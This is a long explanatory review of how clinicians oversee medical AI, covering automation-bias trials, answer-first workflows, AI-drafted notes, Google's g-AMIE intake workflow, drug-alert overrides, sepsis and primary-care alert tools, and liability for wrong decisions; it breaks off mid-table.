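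The group whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group listed the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the errors probably lowered scores about twice as much in the other three. If both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, the first group listed the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the flawed cases. Participants could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

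In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, traffic-light warnings raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points. That is a little over half the amount by which the errors had lowered scores in the 2025 trial. The two trials had similar designs but used different versions of ChatGPT, so this is only a rough estimate of how much of the drop a warning can reverse.

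Experience gives clinicians some protection against accepting wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

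| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and its suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. The radiologists may have been warier than they would be with a more accurate product, but they also knew that their mistakes would not harm patients, which may have made them less careful.

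Everyone in both the ChatGPT trial and the mammography experiment had AI advice. Some of the gap between right and wrong advice therefore reflects the help that right advice gave, and neither study shows whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Automation bias in action*, a smaller 2026 study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, makes that comparison. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the product had missed.

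AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reader caught 71% of these 14 cancers unaided and 39% with the AI, or about ten cancers compared with five or six. The AI had left the cancers unmarked without labelling the women healthy, and readers seem to have treated the lack of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less intently at these cases, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That drop is much smaller than the fall in detection, so the readers may have looked at some of the cancers without reporting them.

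False alarms did much less harm. On the 14 healthy cases that the product had wrongly marked, readers were right 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. In one of these cases, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, which scored its marks at 35% and 10%, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Readers can inspect a false mark and dismiss it, but they have no mark to inspect when the product misses a cancer. The researchers therefore advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers. They also advise against adding more marks, since readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

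This study was small and the researchers deliberately filled it with AI errors, so it measures what happens when the product fails, not its overall value. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a reader study of 150 mammograms, half with cancer, found that AI support made radiologists better overall at telling the two groups apart. The effect of wrong advice also varies in size. In a study from Milan, which AuntMinnieEurope summarises, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

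### Who answers first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer before forming her own may use it as a starting point and look mainly for evidence that fits it, which psychologists call anchoring. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested for this in a skin-disease experiment, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when its recommendation came first, according to Columbia DBMI, and physicians deferred most when a language model's explanation came first as well. Physicians' overall accuracy still held steady when the AI was wrong, so it is unclear how much harm the extra deference did.

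*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2026, suggests the opposite. Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to one of two workflows using a customised GPT-4. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in a written case, read the model's analysis and then answered. In the clinician-first group, physicians answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's response and then revised or kept their answers. In both workflows, the model could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's and criticising each one.

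Physicians in the AI-first group scored 85% and those in the clinician-first group 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than physicians working without AI (75%), and the model alone scored 87%. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the clinician-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, a statistically significant difference.

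It would be a mistake to conclude that AI-first workflows give clinicians more control. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the model did better than the average unaided physician, so anything that made physicians agree with it more often was likely to raise their scores. An invented example shows how average accuracy can hide a loss of control. Suppose that an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases:

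| | Clinician sees the AI's answer first | Clinician answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right when the AI is right (90 cases) | 88 | 83 |
| Final answer right when the AI is wrong (10 cases) | 3 | 6 |
| Total right | 91 | 89 |

The AI-first workflow produces two more right answers. The clinician catches only 30% of the AI's errors instead of 60%, but she wrongly overrides correct advice twice instead of seven times. A hospital that cares only about the total should choose AI-first. It has reason to prefer the other workflow if the AI's errors are unusually dangerous, or if it suspects that the AI is less accurate on the hospital's own patients than in the trial. To choose between them, the hospital needs separate results for right and wrong advice, but Everett and colleagues report only overall scores.

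Their trial also found anchoring in the opposite direction, with the physician's answers influencing the model's. The model was instructed to analyse each case independently, but in the clinician-first group it received the physician's answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the model had answered first. A model that repeats a clinician's diagnoses is a poor check on them, so designers could have the model analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer, and hide the result until the clinician has committed to an answer.

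Clinicians who commit to an answer first can still be misled by bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis, saw a model's response and answered again, then saw the model's reasoning and answered a third time. When the response was biased, their second answers were often no better than their first or were worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help. The estimate is extremely imprecise, and an unchanged answer may mean that the physician was right to keep it.

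With some products, clinicians have no clear point at which to commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that listens to the consultation and suggests diagnoses while the physician is still asking questions. The suggestions can therefore affect both her questions and her conclusions. The study found signs of overreliance.

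### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means adding steps that make users think before they can accept an output. The software might hide the AI's answer until the clinician has entered her own, impose a short delay, show advice only on request, or require a written reason for accepting it. Showing advice only on request is the least demanding of these, and the 2025 ChatGPT trial gives little reason to rely on it. The physicians had to choose to consult the recommendations, but most of them did, and the errors still got through.

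The evidence is better for having the clinician answer first. This order reduced deference in the skin-disease experiment. In the clinician-first group of the GPT-4 trial, physicians scored 6.8 percentage points higher after seeing the model's response than before. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Everett and colleagues could count these changes only because the physicians had recorded an answer beforehand. A hospital that also stored first answers could estimate, once it knew the right diagnoses, how often its clinicians caught the AI's errors and how often they wrongly overrode it. It could not do this if its only record was a signature under the AI's text.

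The extra step of answering first takes time. Cases took an average of 688 seconds in the clinician-first group and 631 seconds in the AI-first group. This 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure. At 92 seconds per case, a physician with 20 such cases a day would need about half an hour more. These were difficult diagnostic puzzles, so the added time could be quite different for a mammogram that takes 25 seconds to read.

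In the trial's surveys, clinicians who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's liked the tool about as much as those who saw the AI's first. In the clinician-first group, 98% enjoyed working with it and 95% said they would use it in their daily job, compared with 96% for both questions in the AI-first group. But the participants were volunteers paid for a one-hour session, and many already used generative AI regularly. Six participants departed from the instructions, all of them in the clinician-first group (14% of that group). Some had pasted in the case without their own answers. If people skip steps while a researcher is supervising them, busy clinicians may well type anything into a compulsory box to get past it.

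Requiring clinicians to answer every case before seeing the AI's output also loses much of the time that AI was supposed to save. The requirement makes most sense where wrong advice could do serious harm and the clinician can form her own opinion. It makes less sense for a routine letter, because she would have to write the whole letter herself first.

### Drafts

A draft is a strong kind of default because the clinician no longer has to produce anything. She checks a finished message or note for faults, which is a different task from working out what the patient needs to be told. Medical Economics describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. Most missed serious mistakes, and all but one sent a message containing an error. The physicians knew the messages were simulated, and the result does not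 show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. A clinician can see a wrong dose in a draft and question it, but if the draft leaves out an allergy, the clinician has to remember it without a prompt. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into clinical notes, makes this point and also gives evidence that human checking can work well. In one study it cites, checking cut clinically significant errors in notes generated by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

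*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. In a five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafted replies, and Physician's Weekly reports no change in the time they spent reading or writing messages.

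The pilots and the simulation measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A clinician can quickly see that a draft is too long or has the wrong tone, and she can discard it without checking any facts. A draft that reads well but contains a false statement is more dangerous. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 patient-portal conversations found AI drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Timothy Burdick, one of the researchers, told Today's Hospitalist that if a doctor has to edit three-quarters of a message, writing it from scratch may take less effort.

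The Dartmouth team also built a system that matches drafts more closely to physicians' own style, which it estimates could save them an hour or two a day. Better style would remove much of the tedious editing, but that editing also makes physicians read the whole message. If drafts sound right even when they contain errors, physicians could catch a smaller share of the errors while becoming more satisfied with the drafts. Hospitals that track only how many drafts clinicians use and how heavily they edit them would see this as an improvement.

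### One click, batches and time

An approval log shows that a clinician pressed a button but not whether she read the text, so it is weak evidence of oversight. Approving items in batches makes the evidence weaker, because one click records many judgments that she may not have made.

An exercise outside medicine gives an idea of what checking AI output is like. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgment, such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to get wrong. The study did not measure how many errors each approach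 caught, and a selective reviewer will miss the AI's confident mistakes among the answers she skips. But a bored reviewer may stop trying, so designers have a practical reason to make the work bearable.

Clinicians can check AI drafts only as thoroughly as their schedules allow. If editing a draft note properly takes 4.5 minutes and a manager schedules one minute, the manager has in effect decided that most notes will go through largely unread. The 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Designers can therefore help by making verification quicker, for example by placing the evidence next to the claim.

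Some services give the reviewing doctor a deadline. Mo, a chat assistant from the telehealth company Alan, assigns each conversation to a doctor, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. This catches mistakes while the patient is still in the conversation, but it needs a doctor on call for every chat.

### g-AMIE: separating intake from decision

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research designed a workflow in which an AI system interviews patients by text and a doctor reviews each case later, so the doctor need not be available during the conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE". It may not give patients individual medical advice, including a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, test or referral.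 The doctor decides what the patient will hear after reviewing the case.

The process has four steps:

1. **Interview.** A dialogue agent asks about symptoms and history, draws up a provisional list of diagnoses and asks further questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to confirm it.
2. **Screening.** Before each reply reaches the patient, a second agent checks it for individual advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times.
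3. **Drafting.** A third agent writes a clinical note with four parts: the patient's account, measurable findings, an assessment with likely diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
4. **Review.** The doctor opens the case in a "clinician cockpit", which shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit the note and the message. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

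The team designed the cockpit with ten outpatient physicians, who asked to see the original transcript. The transcript lets the reviewer compare the note with what the patient typed. Nothing goes out until the reviewer chooses to send it, so an unread case is never approved by default.

To test the workflow, Vedadi and colleagues hired actors to play patients in 60 scripted scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers could not give individual advice, and they had to write the same kind of note and message. Twenty experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. Nineteen other physicians rated the results.

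| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Scripted warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

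The separation largely held. Raters found possible advice in 10% of g-AMIE's interviews and definite advice in none, whereas 15% of the early-career physicians' interviews contained definite advice. But it isn't always clear what counts as advice. Three raters who labelled older AMIE conversations for individual advice agreed only 80% of the time. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

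The human interviewers are a weak benchmark because doctors learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and discuss it with the patient, and nobody had trained this group to hold back from doing so. Vedadi and colleagues, who work for Alphabet and received its funding, warn against treating the comparison as a measure of how well the two groups perform in practice.

Review improved quality much less than the workflow's purpose would suggest. Reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Independent raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in 30 cases. In 26 others they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in the remaining four they had too little information to decide. Edits to the human interviewers' diagnoses tended to help, perhaps because there was more to correct. This pattern is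 expected when a system performs well, because reviewers have few errors to fix and many correct answers they could make worse.

The ratings may understate how well the reviewers did. Reviewers believed that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically important change, and they often added tests or recommended more urgent care. The raters may have had in mind a clinic with different resources. Reviewers were also consistently able to correct details that g-AMIE had made up or misreported, which are easy to check against the transcript. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

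The cockpit did nothing to prevent anchoring. It showed the reviewer a finished diagnosis, plan and message next to the transcript, so she could read the AI's conclusion before forming her own. Vedadi and colleagues did not test a version that hid the assessment until she had recorded a view. Such a version would take longer to use, and reviewers already found the work demanding. This was partly because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the human interviewers' notes, and many of the reviewers' edits only shortened the text.

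Separating intake from decision also limits the doctor to what the interview elicited. By reading the transcript, the doctor can find answers that the note misreports, but not answers to questions that g-AMIE never asked. The system did not cover about a third of the scripted warning symptoms. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them either, but one in the room might notice that the patient is pale or short of breath.

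A study with actors can't show how serious this gap is. Actors follow a script with a known answer and report test findings on request. Real patients forget things, play down their drinking, misunderstand questions or type very little. An actor's condition never worsens while the message waits for review, so the study could not measure the risk of delay. No reviewer had a full waiting room or was on her hundredth case of the week, and a wrong message could not harm anyone. The rate at which reviewers sent messages, 93.3%, is therefore a poor guide to what they would do in a clinic. In interviews, several reviewers said they wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. The cockpit gave them no way to ask a quick question, so a reviewer with a small doubt had to send the message anyway or order a new consultation.

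## Alerts and overrides: how clinicians reject an output

Rejecting an alert often takes a clinician much less work than rejecting a draft, which she has to rewrite. If an alert warns against a drug she has ordered, she may need only one click to let the order go ahead. Researchers call it an override when a clinician sets aside the system's output and keeps to her own decision.

Most of what researchers know about overrides comes from drug alerts, which hospitals have used for more than 20 years. Many of these alerts follow fixed rules, such as a maximum dose, rather than patterns learned from data. They are still a useful guide to how clinicians override AI, because clinicians use the same few buttons to respond to both kinds of warning.

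### Passive displays, soft stops and hard stops

A passive display puts a warning beside the order and requires no response. A soft stop interrupts the clinician, who must close or acknowledge the warning before continuing. A hard stop blocks the order, though the clinician may still be able to proceed after a substantial step such as calling a pharmacist, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. These terms are not standard. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any prompt that a prescriber must answer, so a hospital that reports having hard stops may mean only that prescribers must answer a yes-or-no question.

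*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to interruptive prompts than to passive ones. Postponing a prompt saved them no time, partly because it came back. In the review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only interruptive alerts had support from randomised trials. All its studies of passive alerts reported good results, but none was randomised.

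Hard stops change behaviour most, but they can delay treatment that patients need. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital that made physicians phone the laboratory if they wanted to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They did so for only 3% of the blocked orders, and the hospital avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years, not counting the physicians' time on the phone. A randomised trial by Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that came close to blocking orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

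With a hard stop, the person who wrote the rule decides in advance for patients they will never meet. That is reasonable for a duplicate blood test, where a clinician can get an exception by making a phone call, but much less reasonable for a treatment that some patients need urgently.

Designers can also make one answer harder to give than the other. A clinician who must give a reason for rejecting an output, but not for accepting it, has an incentive to accept. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports 480,000 simulated reviews of AI assessments of depression and trauma, in which a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. The reviewers were software, and the program represented the friction of this step by turning weakly favoured overrides into acceptances. The increase therefore partly reflects that assumption, and the 23% is not a reliable estimate of what psychologists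 would do.

### What an override involves

For an override to give a clinician control, she has to notice the output, reject it, usually give a reason, and see her alternative take effect. Override records can be misleading about each of these steps.

Clinicians sometimes dismiss an alert without reading it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss an alert that could have prevented harm. The log records the same click whether the alert was a false alarm or a useful warning.

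Clinicians who override an alert often give no reason or an uninformative one. In two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that the most common reasons at a hospital in Medina were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). A doctor who chooses one of these reasons may be following part of the advice, even though the log records a rejection, or may be in a hurry and choosing the first option on the menu.

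Clinicians may also accept an alert's recommendation without carrying it out. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that offered primary care doctors a ready-made prescription for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. When doctors accepted the default order, they signed it only about a third of the time, so most of these patients got no new prescription from it.

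### What an override rate can't show

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The higher rates may reflect the volume of alerts rather than carelessness. In one group of Saudi hospitals, inpatient orders generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs, too many for doctors to change the plan each time. A low override rate isn't necessarily good either, since clinicians who follow every alert, right or wrong, also have one.

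Suppose that three wards each receive 100 alerts:

| | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that are right | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Right alerts followed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong alerts followed | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Overrides that are appropriate | 90 of 90 | 40 of 90 | 5 of 5 |

Wards A and B have the same override rate, but Ward A has excellent doctors and a bad alert system, while doctors in Ward B ignore 50 warnings they should have followed. Reviewers can tell the two wards apart by judging whether each override was appropriate. That check would miss the problem in Ward C, where every override is appropriate but doctors also follow 85 wrong alerts. To find uncritical acceptance, reviewers also have to judge whether doctors were right to follow the alerts they accepted.

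Override rates can vary widely even for a single alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them process the drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), but the rate was 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before and about 4% for those who hadn't. Family doctors may know that a patient has tolerated the drug for years. Emergency staff may have had good reason to switch painkillers, or they may have followed the alert without much thought. The rates alone don't show which.

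### Judging each response

Reviewers usually judge an override by comparing the patient's record with published guidelines to decide whether the doctor had good grounds. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The range was 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Some of this variation comes from differences in the alerts and some from differences in the reviewers' criteria, so comparisons between hospitals can mislead.

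Reviewers' judgments about whether an override was appropriate seem to be related to patient harm. HealthLeaders reports on a study of 2,448 overridden alerts in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Reviewers considered 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. The others were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. Forcing doctors to comply with these alerts would have prevented the inappropriate overrides, but also about four times as many appropriate ones.

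In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022), Park, Chae and colleagues assessed whether physicians were right to accept alerts, as well as whether they were right to override them. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patients' records for 382 passive alerts from an emergency department in Seoul.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Could not be judged |
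|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient (28) | 13 followed | 15 overridden | 0 |
| Alert irrelevant (354) | 340 overridden | 8 followed | 6 |

If an irrelevant alert counts as the system's error, the physicians caught 96% of the errors (340 of 354) by overriding them. They also wrongly overrode 54% of the relevant alerts (15 of 28). One would expect this from people who have learned that an alert is nearly always wrong.

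The table also allows a rough estimate of the alerts' effect. Without them, 28 orders would have needed changing, assuming the physicians had left every order alone. With them, 15 orders still needed changing and physicians wrongly changed eight others, for a total of 23 errors. The 382 alerts therefore prevented a net five errors, excluding the six responses that the reviewers could not judge.

Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the department's other alerts may have been better. The reviewers' agreement was only moderate on whether an alert was relevant and only fair on whether the response was appropriate. Computer logs may also undercount overrides. The computer had recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, but reviewers found that in at least 155 of these cases the physician had kept the order or entered the same prescription again within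 48 hours.

### TREWS: a benefit that depended on the response

Researchers at Johns Hopkins built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning to find hospital patients who may have sepsis. When it flags a patient, a clinician evaluates the patient and confirms or dismisses the alert.

In *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), Henry, Adams and colleagues studied two years of use at five hospitals. TREWS identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of all its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. For every 100 alerts, they confirmed about 34, evaluated about 55 without confirming them, and left 11 unevaluated. Clinicians can dismiss drug alerts by reflex, but they looked at nearly all the TREWS alerts. Those who had dealt with a TREWS alert before were more likely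 to respond to the next one.

A companion paper by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. If a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than if nobody did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for how ill the patients were. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%. The median time to the first antibiotic order was also 1.85 hours shorter for patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly.

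These results are consistent with the alert saving lives when clinicians act on it, but they don't prove it, because clinicians weren't randomly assigned to respond quickly. Patients with textbook symptoms may be easier both to confirm and to treat, and a ward with enough nurses may do everything sooner. The comparison also covers only patients who turned out to have sepsis, so it leaves out the harm from false alarms, such as unnecessary antibiotics. The results can't be assumed to hold for other sepsis alerts, such as the Epic sepsis model.

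### AI Consult: interrupting only for the worst problems

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes and decisions during visits. The tool uses a language model from OpenAI and grades its response by colour. Green means that it found no problem. Yellow is a passive display, with advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a soft stop that marks a possible danger to the patient. The clinician must open and acknowledge it before continuing, but may then keep the original decision. This design reserves interruptions for the cases that seem to need them.

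*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who did not, over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The software also ran in the comparison group, but clinicians there could not see its output. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. Visits in that group ended with a red warning still in place about half as often as visits in the comparison group.

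The fall in red warnings is harder to interpret than the fall in errors. The model that raised the warning was also used to determine whether the problem was gone, so a clinician could clear a mistaken red warning by making a sound plan worse or by rewording the notes. The physicians' ratings are better evidence because they came from outside the system. Penda coached clinicians in using the tool and tracked how they responded, so a clinic that only installed the software might see less improvement. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

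Reducing errors has not yet measurably improved patients' health. Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in whether patients reported getting better, and the later Kenyan trial found none in treatment failure. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician writes, so only a very large trial could detect a benefit to the few for whom the error mattered. A benefit from TREWS would be easier to detect, because a delay of two hours can affect whether a sepsis patient survives.

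### Unequal costs for patient and doctor

Rejecting an AI diagnosis can take a doctor far more effort than overriding a drug alert, which takes a click. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her decision, justify it and reassure the patient. If the tool then proves right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable for it.

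An invented example shows how this could change her decision. Suppose that an unnecessary biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 19. If p is the probability of cancer, a biopsy is better for the patient when

p × 19 > (1 − p) × 1

which means when p is above 5%. Now add the doctor's own costs: 0.3 units of trouble for every rejection and 10 units of legal and professional risk for every cancer she misses after rejecting the output. If she weighs these as heavily as the patient's harm, she accepts the tool's advice when

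p × (19 + 10) + 0.3 > (1 − p) × 1

This lowers the biopsy threshold to about 2.3%. A patient with a 3% chance of cancer now gets a biopsy, which is worse for her on balance than not having one, although the doctor has read the scan correctly and is formally free to disagree.

With drug alerts, unlike AI diagnosis, accepting the output is usually more work than rejecting it, because the clinician has to rewrite the order. This may partly explain why clinicians seem so stubborn in studies of drug alerts and so compliant in studies of AI diagnosis. Designers can reduce the imbalance by making both responses about equally easy to record, but they can do little about the fear of being sued.

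### Who answers for a wrong decision

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that the usual arrangement, in which software recommends and a clinician decides, leaves the clinician with the blame for faults she could not have found. She may not know, for example, that a diabetes tool is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. She draws away liability as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Makers also have a commercial reason to keep this arrangement, because a product sold as decision support gets to market faster and more cheaply than one that makes the diagnosis.

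Their legal argument concerns England and Wales. An injured patient could sue the software company, but she would have to identify a defect in an opaque product and prove that it harmed her, which requires expensive experts. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. Suing over the clinician's negligence is cheaper and needs less evidence. The clinician's employer normally pays, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. The clinician could then seek a contribution from the software company, unless its contract rules that out. The European Union has since adopted a directive that extends product liability to software, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026.

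Hospitals can add to the problem. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) imagine a clinic that buys an accurate system, reduces its physicians to checking outputs and then gives them more patients because checking is quick. The physicians soon approve every output. If one of these approvals harms a patient, the physician may be blamed even though her managers set the workload.

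Doctors' organisations in the United States have similar worries. In 2024 Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected to a new federal rule on discrimination by algorithms. Law360 quotes him as saying that "you, solely the clinician, are liable now" if an algorithm leads to discrimination that harms a patient. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. By October, provider groups were urging the agency to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. In an earlier round of comments, hospitals and medical groups had said that monitoring after sale was the manufacturers'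 job, according to Healthcare Dive.

Provider groups gain if somebody else pays, but there are good arguments for keeping clinicians accountable. The developer never meets the patient, so only the clinician can learn that a patient has stopped taking her tablets or would refuse surgery. If the software company is liable for the result, the clinician has less reason to ask. Giorgetti and colleagues oppose placing all the liability on physicians, but still want them to oversee these systems because they can catch errors and bring in the patient's values. Injured patients can also get compensation most easily by suing a clinician. They would be worse off if the law prevented this without making it easier to sue developers.

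These arguments support holding the clinician responsible for what she could have known and done, but not for a hidden flaw in the training data or a schedule that allows her 15 seconds per case. If the thyroid tool regularly mistakes cysts for cancer and its maker knows this, the maker should answer for the needless biopsies, while the doctor should answer for ignoring an earlier biopsy result in the patient's file. Courts would find many cases less clear than these, and Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal for developers and clinicians to share the risk through a common insurance scheme.

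Lawton and colleagues would also change the software. A diabetes tool could predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient would discuss the options. The doctor would then have no single recommendation to override. By contrast, the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II wants developers, in the long run, to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that it can work safely where few experts are available, according to The Regulatory Review. A maker that had shown its product to be safe without a doctor would find it harder to blame the doctor when the product failed.

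### Training models on overrides

If clinicians often know something that the software doesn't, their overrides could help to improve it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using overrides as training data. Developers already train language models on people's choices between two answers. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else is also choosing between two options, but with far more expertise and with real consequences that the system can observe later.

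An override can have several causes, and the model should not learn the same lesson from each. Singh and colleagues use the example of a drug for heart failure, an SGLT2 inhibitor, and distinguish five types:

| Type of override | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has told the doctor something that is not in the record | The information that the model receives |
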